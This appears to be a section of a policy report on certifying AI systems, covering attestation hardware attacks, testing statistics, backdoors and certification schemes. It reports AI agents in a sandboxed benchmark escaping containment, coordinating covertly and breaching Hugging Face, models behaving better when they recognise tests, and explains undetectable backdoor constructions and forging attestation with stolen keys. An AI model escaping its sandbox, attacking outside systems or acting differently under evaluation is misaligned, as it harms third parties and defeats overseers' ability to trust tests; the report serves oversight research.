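Neither company treated the results as a defect in its product. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise keeps the company's existing exclusion of such attacks, and lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. After Battering RAM, Intel also urged customers to protect their machines physically and said that an encryption feature on some Xeon processors can provide additional protection.

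The exclusion is reasonable when the customer trusts the data centre's operator to guard the building. TEE.fail requires physical access and, according to a press account quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), control of the operating system's kernel. A remote hacker or another customer of the same cloud company does not normally have both. The hospital is therefore still protected against many attackers, but possibly not against a dishonest technician with access to the machine.

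But companies that build on these products sometimes promise more. Asad and Grunseid list "someone with physical access" among those who could read a model's data without confidential computing, and say the technology closes this gap. Their test server had a Xeon 6 processor, which Intel lists as affected by TEE.fail.

The processor's threat model also doesn't match the GPU's. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's threat model includes attackers who tap the connection between processor and GPU or physically remove the GPU, and excludes only sophisticated physical attacks such as opening the chip's package. Yet the GPU depends on a processor whose makers exclude even attacks that use a cheap device on the memory bus. A developer could claim resistance to physical tapping in a security target for the GPU alone and leave the processor in the operational environment, which evaluators would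 have to assume was secure.

The vendors' argument fails when the party being checked owns the machine. Chuang and colleagues found this situation in blockchain services that let anyone join with their own server if it passes attestation. The operator of such a server has physical possession of it, unlimited time and full control of the operating system. In BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum, a dishonest operator could profit undetected from advance knowledge of other people's trades.

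An AI company reporting its computation to a regulator would be in the same position. It could use a key extracted from one server to sign false reports about the others. If the regulator kept a register of servers and required each one to answer with its own key, the company would have to attack every server it wanted to misrepresent. That may not be much harder, since the account that Schneier quotes describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. At that speed, the company could attack 1,000 servers in 50 hours with one set of equipment, not counting the time to open and prepare them.

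Checking for revoked certificates would help only after someone discovered the theft, and the owner would have no reason to report it. Certifying the product would be useful only if the laboratory tested for physical attacks, in which case the low cost of these attacks would count against the product under ENISA's scoring rules.

Since the disclosure, some blockchain services have begun to verify that a server is in a secure cloud data centre, or to accept only particular processors at known sites. Chuang and colleagues recommend both measures. These work if an independent company runs the site. If the AI company owns the data centre, the regulator needs its own inspectors or a tamper-resistant enclosure, and much of the assurance then comes from those rather than from the signed report.

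### Signed claims about models and data

Ordinary attestation identifies the software a machine started, but a regulator may want to know which data went into a model or what it scored on a test. Property attestation produces signed evidence for such claims. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) designed a version for large generative models and built it on an Intel TDX server with an H100 GPU.

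Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on a confidential dataset. PAL*M runs inside a confidential virtual machine, which loads the original model, the data and the training settings. It hashes each input, fine-tunes the model and hashes the result. The processor includes these hashes in its signed report, along with the name of the operation, a random challenge and the GPU's attestation. A regulator can check the signatures and compare the hashes with known values without seeing the data or the model.

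Large datasets make this harder. They may not fit in protected memory, so the virtual machine has to read records from an ordinary disk, where the server's owner could alter them between the initial check and their use. PAL*M therefore hashes each record at the moment it reads it. Training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result each time. PAL*M instead uses a multiset hash, which depends on which records it has read but not on their order:

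MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

Here *M* is the collection of records, *h(b)* turns a record *b* into a number, and *M_b* is how many times that record occurs. The multiplication takes place in a finite number system, so the program keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. For example, if the prime is 11 and three records have the values 3, 5 and 7, the product is 105 and the result is 6, regardless of the order of the records. If an attacker replaces the second record with one whose value is 4, the product is 84 and the result is 7. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime to make it infeasible to find a different collection with the same result.

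Each record is also hashed together with its position number. Otherwise, the owner could return a different record from the one the program requested, and so control the training order without changing the final hash.

The table gives some of the measured times. Chantasantitam and colleagues express overhead as a share of the total time with PAL*M running, and in their abstract they report that it is below 11% for common operations. The last column shows the increase over the same work without PAL*M, calculated from their timings, which gives higher figures.

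| Operation | Without PAL*M | With PAL*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data in protected memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.01% |
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on the MMLU benchmark, data on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 13% |
| Chat session with Llama-3.1-8B | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 13% |
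| Single inference with Llama-3.1-8B | 14.54 s | 43.31 s | 198% |
| Calculating statistics on a dataset on disk | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 74% |

Hashing a record from disk takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds whatever the operation, which is a small share of the time for slow work such as fine-tuning but a large share for quick work such as counting words. For a single inference, PAL*M spent about 27 seconds on hashing, almost as long as for the whole chat session, and most of that time presumably went on the 15 GB model. It would be practical for a provider to attest whole sessions, but probably not every separate answer.

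Several attestations can form a chain. One could show that a model with a particular hash achieved a certain score, and another that the same model produced a customer's answer. The customer could then check that the model in use was the one tested, which would address part of the version problem in certifying AI systems. The chain would not show that the test was good, or that the company had reported all its other models and training runs.

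The experiments were also small by current standards. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and the prototype used one GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine in a larger training run could attest its own share of the data, and that a verifier could combine the hashes. They leave the problem of corrupt machines to future work.

The threat model lets the attacker control the hypervisor, the disk and the network. It excludes denial of service and physical attacks, including memory interposers and swapped GPUs, and leaves side channels to separate defences. Within these limits, a formal proof in the verification tool Tamarin shows that an attacker cannot forge the evidence. The proof assumes that Intel's attestation keys remain secret. TEE.fail had broken that assumption a few months earlier for anyone with physical access to the server. An owner with a stolen Provisioning Certification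 Key could sign a claim that a model had passed a test that was never run.

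## What testing a model cannot show about its later behaviour

Even if an accelerator resists every physical attack and attestation correctly identifies the model loaded on it, the customer still doesn't know how the model will behave. Evaluators can only observe what it did in their tests, so a certificate about its behaviour has to be based on an inference from those tests to later use.

### How many failures a clean result permits

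If a model fails with probability *p* on each use, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, evaluators can rule out any value of *p* that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of approximately

p < 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The calculation is the one for sampling chips, run in reverse.

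If a laboratory runs 10,000 tests on a chatbot and sees no failure, the failure rate is below about 0.03%. At 10 million uses a day, there could still be up to 3,000 failures a day. The laboratory would need 30 million tests without a failure to lower that limit to one a day. A single failure among the original 10,000 tests would raise the limit to about 4,700 a day.

The tests have to be independent. If the laboratory writes 100 prompts and makes 100 reworded copies of each, and all copies of a prompt pass or fail together, it has in effect run only 100 tests. The limit then rises to 3%, or 300,000 failures a day.

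Tests have to resemble real use. Suppose a model handles 10 million requests a day and always fails on one rare kind, which accounts for one request in 10,000. It then fails 1,000 times a day. A laboratory that draws 10,000 prompts at random from real use has a 37% chance of getting none of that kind, and one that writes its own prompts may not think to include it.

For agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, evaluators must also decide what counts as one use. An agent with a failure rate of 0.03% per action has a 26% chance of at least one failure over a task of 1,000 actions, if the actions fail independently.

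Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the tests on its flagship model, OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Like TÜV Austria's statistical tests, the 3/n limit gives no protection against an attacker who chooses the inputs, and whoever trained the model is best placed to choose them.

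*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But a dishonest company could build in a backdoor and then sell applicants instructions for changing a few digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves their loans.

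"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as a classifier together with a secret key. Whoever holds the key can take any input, change it slightly and reverse the classifier's decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at telling the classifier from one that honest training would have produced. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, so a tester with unlimited computing time might still detect the backdoor.

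The paper contains results for two kinds of tester.

| | Tester can only submit inputs | Tester also sees the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers covered | Any | Two types of network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Certain lattice problems are hard, or, for the other type, the planted-clique problem is |
| Someone who sees an altered input | Cannot produce another | Can alter other inputs in the same way, at least for the lattice version |
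| Effect of further training | Most natural versions survive it | Open question |

The first result uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature, and changes the classifier's decision when the signature is valid. A laboratory could submit billions of inputs without triggering the checker, because triggering it would require forging a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the checker from someone who reads the code, so an evaluation that includes the implementation, as at EAL4, might find it.

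The second result removes that hope for some simple networks. One type, known as random Fourier features, classifies an input *x* by the sign of

∑ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

The trainer draws the vectors *gᵢ* and offsets *bᵢ* at random, and training sets only the weights *wᵢ*. A dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the key to *x* then shifts each term by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the decision. A tester would have to solve a lattice problem of the kind that post-quantum cryptography relies on to tell these numbers from those an honest trainer would draw.

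In this construction, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Property attestation is meant to prove that a company used the right program and dataset, but such proof would not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered the source of the random numbers.

The white-box result means that a clean inspection of a finished model cannot, in general, support the claim that the model has no backdoor. The same applies to certificates of robustness against manipulated inputs. Even if someone invented a training method that guaranteed robustness, a dishonest trainer with an undetectable backdoor for that method could supply a classifier that looked identical to a robust one but misclassified some altered version of every input. The result does not extend to large language models, which have many layers, all adjusted in training, and it is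 not evidence that any vendor has planted such a backdoor.

Retraining the model briefly may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

A certifier could instead examine how the developer trained the model. The customer could supply the random numbers used in training, or several servers could generate them jointly so that one honest server would be enough. The developer would then prove cryptographically that it had followed the procedure, which takes considerably more computation than the training alone. This suits a customer who has specified the training method and only needs computing power, but it is much less useful to one who hires a developer for its expertise, because the developer then chooses the method.

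### Poisoned data, and removal without detection

A backdoor can also enter a model through poisoned training data, without the developer's knowledge. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker limited to this route cannot achieve the same secrecy. If the attacker installs a trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can rerun the procedure and learn it too. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction.

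The defender needs full access to the model and a supply of inputs already labelled as triggers or harmless. An auditor with no reason to suspect a backdoor has no such inputs. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from discovering that a model has a backdoor, and proves nothing about discovery. The result does not affect the 2022 constructions, because their trainer plants the backdoor through the random numbers or the network itself.

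Another possibility is to remove backdoors without looking for them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. The chance of an error in any of the three additions is at most 45%. Because that is below half, the user can repeat the procedure many times with new random numbers and take the most common answer, which is almost certainly right.

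The method works for addition because the correct answers have a known structure, and it works for a model only if the model's correct answers have one too. If they are close to a linear function of the inputs, the user can query the model at two random points on a line through the input of interest and extrapolate from them. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of any points that the attacker corrupted. Similar methods work for polynomial functions and for a class that includes shallow decision trees.

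Extrapolation magnifies small errors. To guarantee accuracy within δ, the basic version for linear functions requires the original model to be accurate within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs, where *n* is the number of input variables. For example, a model that values houses from 100 variables would have to be right within 50 cents on most houses to guarantee that every cleaned valuation is right within €1,000. An improved version relaxes this requirement if the noise in the true prices is harmless.

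The approach's only security assumption concerns the data, so the user does not have to trust the model's developer. The user can also check the model's average accuracy with a random sample. But nobody has shown that correct answers to a chatbot's users follow any such simple function. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work on real models.

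### Models that recognise tests

A model can also behave differently in tests if it recognises them, even when its developer is honest. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and they usually measure it by looking for remarks about testing in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

*SayDo* (2026) is a benchmark that compares how safely models behave in chat and when they control a simulated robot. In hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, the reasoning indicated a suspicion of being tested in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of closed-loop episodes, where the model acts repeatedly and sees the results. Most cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. OpenAI's models returned too little reasoning for a reliable figure.

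*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a 9% rate of test awareness from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models. These counts are probably too low, because Anthropic also found that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did not always express this awareness in its written reasoning. The percentages come from different tasks and detection methods, so they do not show a trend.

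A model's ability to recognise a test matters for certification only if it changes the model's behaviour. In the *SayDo* experiments, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Differences between tasks may explain part of the gap, since an obviously dangerous request could both arouse suspicion and make refusal more likely. *SayDo* also reports that awareness of being tested did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, the model noted that refusal might be the correct response to a test but still carried out the unsafe instruction.

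*The Evaluation Differential* describes stronger evidence from an experiment by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research. A model behaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being evaluated. Awareness of a test can therefore improve the result, at least for the behaviour they measured.

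A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them weakens the 3/n limit, and more tests of the same kind cannot fix this. Suppose it recognises 9,000 of 10,000 tests. Only the other 1,000 provide evidence about ordinary use, and the laboratory may not know which ones they are. The limit therefore rises from 3,000 failures a day to 30,000.

A laboratory can at least measure how recognisable its tests are. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that does this for existing benchmarks by mixing records of tests with records of real use. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which examined 37 open models, warns that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. For example, a model may respond to the format of a test question without recognising more broadly that it is being tested.

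### When the test environment did not hold

Test results also rest on assumptions about the environment in which evaluators run the model. Several of these assumptions proved wrong at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It kept the agents in sandboxes (closed environments with no direct internet access) and had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

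The agents were barred from direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI explains that from 8 July the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in this service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

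OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of the evaluation organisation's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that the package service was not designed to separate its users' activity. About 1,200 agents communicated through it, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Besides being a security failure, this meant that the test runs were not independent, so counting them as 1,200 separate observations would have overstated the evidence.

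A less obvious assumption was that the agents could solve their tasks by legitimate means. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

In Common Criteria terms, the sandbox was part of the operational environment, so a certificate for the model could have remained accurate throughout the attack, but it would not have helped Hugging Face.

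After agents compromised the package service in late June, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable paths, removed a shared credential from new workloads and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Within days, agents were using a different flaw. OpenAI concluded that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because environments change and people accidentally introduce new gaps. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, with current systems, AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

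### How the evaluated model changes

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the instructions and safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its assigned task. The company used it to compare the simple prompts it uses for research models with the system prompt and harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to tools) from its products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the product configuration could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100.

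The comparison shows how much a result can depend on components outside the weights, although OpenAI made the measurements itself, on one benchmark, and gives only the most favourable end of the range. Evaluators could greatly underestimate what the same model would do under a customer's simpler prompt if they tested only the product configuration, or overestimate the product's danger if they tested only the research configuration.

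A hash of the weights, or an attestation that includes it, reveals only some of the relevant changes.

| Change after the test | New weights? | What the earlier tests leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a customer's data | Yes | Any behaviour that the new training affected, including behaviour unrelated to its purpose |
| Provider's model update | Yes | Potentially everything, even if the product keeps its name |
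| New system prompt | No | How the model weighs the new instructions against users' requests |
| New tool or data source | No | Actions that were impossible during the test, and instructions hidden in the new data |
| More time to reason | No | Strategies that the model reaches only after long effort |

The incident also supports the last row. OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning budget were more likely to join the unauthorised communication, and some had far larger budgets than its products allow. A certificate that specified the weights, prompt and tools but not the reasoning budget would have omitted a factor that affected the result.

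Further training can change a model's behaviour gradually. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the attack and found that the model probed its environment beyond the permitted limits more often as training progressed. If an early version had passed a test, that would have been little evidence of how the final version would behave.

Re-evaluating a model after every change would be expensive, and some changes matter much more than others. But assurance continuity relies on an impact analysis, which is much harder for a fine-tuned model because the developer cannot isolate one part of the weights and show that the rest of the model's behaviour does not depend on it. A new system prompt can also affect every answer, even though it changes only a page of text.

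### What runtime monitoring adds

Monitoring a model in use avoids the question of whether tests resemble reality. A monitor can examine each request, the model's written reasoning and its actions, then alert staff or block an action. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this assessment itself, after the breach, when it already knew what to look for.

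Even an accurate monitor creates a lot of work for staff. Suppose the chatbot with 10 million daily uses fails 3,000 times a day, and its monitor catches 99% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless uses. Staff would receive about 2,970 genuine alerts and 10,000 false ones each day, and the monitor would miss 30 failures. The 99% figure would also have to come from tests, which have all the limits described above.

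An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. Evaluators could test that rule with drills.

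Monitors that read a model's reasoning also depend on what the model writes, so they miss reasoning that never appears in the text, as *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out. The critique adds that evaluators from the same model family as the model under test may agree because they share assumptions. Monitoring may also become less effective with newer models. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), so a failure that monitors miss could do more harm.

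Some harm happens too quickly for an alert to prevent it. OpenAI offers a mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs special permission before the first model can carry it out. In preliminary tests, the second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI examined from the incident, but an attacker, or an agent that keeps trying, may need only one action that it misses.

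Staff can also review a random sample of real uses, whether or not the monitor flagged them. If they examined 10,000 a day for 30 days and found no failures, the limit would fall from 3,000 failures a day to 100. Because the sample is random, it represents real use. But the method requires reviewers who recognise every failure and customers who agree to have their conversations read, and the result applies only to the past month.

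### Incident reports and repeated tests

Incident reports can provide evidence that the developer may lack. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI named its own models five days later. The two companies linked the models to the attack by comparing stolen credentials and other traces. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, OpenAI would have had fewer ways to find out how far its agents had gone.

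Incident reports cannot provide a failure rate, because they cover only the incidents that someone noticed and disclosed, by choice or duty, and they may leave the cause unclear. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 complete transcripts, but OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. The investigators had so much text to read that they had to rely on AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. The investigators did not examine the earlier incidents in training or check OpenAI's own report.

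METR wants outsiders conducting a fuller investigation to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A certification scheme could make this access a condition of the certificate, so investigators would not have to negotiate it after an incident.

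Repeated testing can show whether an update has made a known problem worse, and whether an environment can still contain a model. OpenAI plans to have its own models regularly attack its research systems to check that the security boundaries still work. These tests reveal only the weaknesses that the attacking models can find. A more capable model may find one they missed, so the tests have to improve along with the models being contained.

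Developers cannot simply add up clean test results from successive versions of a model. Suppose a company releases an update every week and runs 10,000 tests on each, with no failures. After a year it has 520,000 clean tests, which would put the upper limit on failures at about 58 a day if the model had stayed the same. But each release is a different model, so the company can use the combined figure only if it has grounds to believe that no update raised the failure rate. Otherwise, only the latest 10,000 tests count, and the limit is still 3,000 a day.

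## Certificates and audits now offered for AI systems

A company that wants outside evidence about its AI can already buy several kinds of certificate and audit. Some cover the company's procedures, and others cover one product, one agent or compliance with a law. The insurer that processes claims with a language model could buy most of them, but they would provide very different evidence about the doctored invoice.

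### Management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide who deals with them, audit itself and correct what it finds. It must also list which of the standard's controls it applies and justify any it leaves out. An outside auditor then reads the documents, interviews staff and samples the records. Under the general rules for management-system certificates, a certificate lasts three years and the auditor returns every year.

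The auditor might ask the insurer who approved the claims model and whether anyone had considered hidden instructions in invoices, but would not test the model with such an invoice. If the insurer had recorded the risk and accepted it for sound business reasons, it could keep its certificate even though the attack worked.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an American assessment firm, had certified its management system. The certificate covers how the company governs its work, so the many models Anthropic has released since then have not made it obsolete. However, a customer can infer little about any particular model from a management-system certificate.

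A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certifiers, adding rules on AI, including what auditors must know, to the general requirements for bodies that certify management systems. The British Standards Institution, a UK standards and certification company, sells both the standard and the certification. Its global digital director, Mark Thirwell, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked audit providers, according to National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers*.

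### Product risk and application performance

In October 2026 the British Standards Institution launched three more schemes, described in Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Two are voluntary assessments of individual products, and the third concerns biometric systems under the EU AI Act.

The AI Risk Management Assessment examines how well a developer identifies and controls the risks of what the British Standards Institution calls "a specific AI product, model, module or system". Assessors use ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A company that passes receives a technical report, a mark it can display and a certificate that refers to both frameworks. The scheme is meant for products that do not legally require assessment by an outside body.

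At the insurer, an assessor would look for controls on the claims application itself, such as the €500 payment limit, and for evidence that they work. This would address the doctored invoice more directly than a management-system audit would. But both frameworks are guidance for organisations to adapt, and neither lists tests with pass marks, as a protection profile might. Two products with the same certificate may therefore have quite different controls.

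The second scheme, the British Standards Institution's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, independently tests outputs against "defined, measurable criteria". It covers finished applications, such as chatbots and summarisation tools, together with the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards. Testers can measure whether answers are correct, relevant and consistent with the facts, and how often they are toxic.

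If the insurer's application reads the amount correctly on 980 of the testers' 1,000 ordinary invoices, its error rate on similar invoices is probably between 1% and 3%, which helps the insurer decide how many claims a clerk should check. But none of the qualities that Biometric Update lists concerns deliberate attacks, so the insurer would have to ask for a separate test with doctored invoices. The British Standards Institution also sells a more general performance assessment that covers robustness.

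Customers receive an evaluation of the results, including strengths and areas for improvement. If a customer such as an insurer changes its application's system prompt a month later, the evaluation still describes the old version.

### Agents

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification and insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. According to Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to audit against it, the auditor collects evidence, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. AIUC uses thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents and repeats the tests every quarter.

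The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) did its first AIUC-1 assessment for Cresta, whose AI platform handles customer service. AIUC-1 auditors review an agent's production code, configuration and logs, so the evidence covers the system customers use, not only a demonstration copy. AIUC observed Sensiba's work before granting it full accreditation. Sensiba's announcement contains no test results for Cresta's agents, and neither firm says how many scenarios an agent may fail.

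Of the voluntary schemes, AIUC-1 comes closest to testing for attacks like the doctored invoice, because its testers deliberately try to make an agent misbehave. If the insurer's agent resisted 3,000 independent attempts, its failure rate on similar attempts would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. That estimate doesn't cover a fraudster who invents a different trick. AIUC-1 tests agents every quarter, whereas a smartcard certificate lasts five years, but an insurer that updates its agent every week would still release about 13 versions between tests.

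### Legal conformity in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to show, through a conformity assessment, that the systems meet the law. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider can do this itself, without an outside body. It checks its quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. The insurer's claims application is probably not on the list. Systems that set prices for life or health insurance are on it, but their providers can still do the assessment themselves.

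Biometric systems are the main exception. These include remote identification, emotion recognition, and some systems that sort people into groups, but not systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The provider can assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards covering the requirements. Otherwise it needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out these assessments.

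A company selling cameras that identify people in a crowd might have a notified body assess its system. The notified body reviews the technical documentation and the quality management system, and can examine the datasets. If the company's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must carry out its own. It can get access to the trained model only when other reasonable ways of checking have failed. The certificate lasts up to four years. The company needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. A system that keeps learning may change without new approval in ways the company specified at the first assessment.

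The third of the British Standards Institution's October schemes follows this procedure, but only as a pilot. Biometric Update reports that the company is still seeking designation, and until it is designated, its service can only help providers prepare. The Dutch Accreditation Council accredited DEKRA, a German testing company, for the same biometric work in March, but DEKRA has not announced a designation. Accreditation confirms that a body is competent, but the body must also be designated before it can issue the certificate the law requires. The British Standards Institution advertises its service as "accredited conformity assessment supporting CE certification", which a buyer could mistake for the certificate itself.

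An amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved providers' deadline for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover is now 2 August 2028.

Providers can also use EN 18286, a new European standard for quality management. According to IT Brief New Zealand, following it gives a presumption of conformity with the Act's quality management rules, but the EU must first publish the standard's reference, as with prEN 18282. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give this presumption.

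| Scheme | Object examined | Evidence used | Is the model tested? | Validity period | What triggers reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | Documents, interviews, records | No | Three years | Annual visits; major changes to the organisation |
| AI Risk Management Assessment | One product, model, module or system | Evidence of risk controls | Not necessarily | None given at launch | None given at launch |
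| AI Performance Assessment for language models | A finished application | Measured outputs | Yes, as part of the application | None given at launch | None given at launch |
| AIUC-1 | An agent or system of agents | Code, settings, logs, adversarial tests | Yes, as part of the agent | Depends on continued testing | Every quarter |
| EU AI Act, notified body | A high-risk biometric system | Documentation, quality system, data | If the provider's own tests are inadequate | Up to four years | Changes that affect compliance or purpose |
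| EU AI Act, self-assessment | Most other listed high-risk systems | The provider's own documentation and tests | By the provider | No certificate | Substantial modification |

### American state laws and the White House accord

US lawmakers have focused on developers of the most capable models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. Illinois went furthest with Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026.

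The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, and neither California nor New York had an equivalent. Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's requirements for a frontier AI framework, which is the developer's plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, and that neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result.

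The audit therefore resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 audit more than a laboratory's attack on a product. The developer writes its own framework, much as a Common Criteria vendor writes its own security target, and could get a clean audit with either a cautious framework or a lax one that met the law's minimum. A version of the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly limits "catastrophic risk" to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, a threshold far above the harm from cheating an insurer with a doctored invoice.

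Between audits, Illinois will receive summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports could show, months before the next audit, that a framework has failed.

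The penalties are small for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is at most 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. A public finding of non-compliance might cost a developer more in lost customers than the fine.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, notes that most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year.

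Designation might work roughly as described in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier version of SB 813. A state agency would designate auditors with demonstrated expertise as "independent verification organizations", which could check a model against either state law or an "advanced safety standard". Neither law appears to require developers to commission an audit, so the immediate effect may be to help buyers identify qualified auditors.

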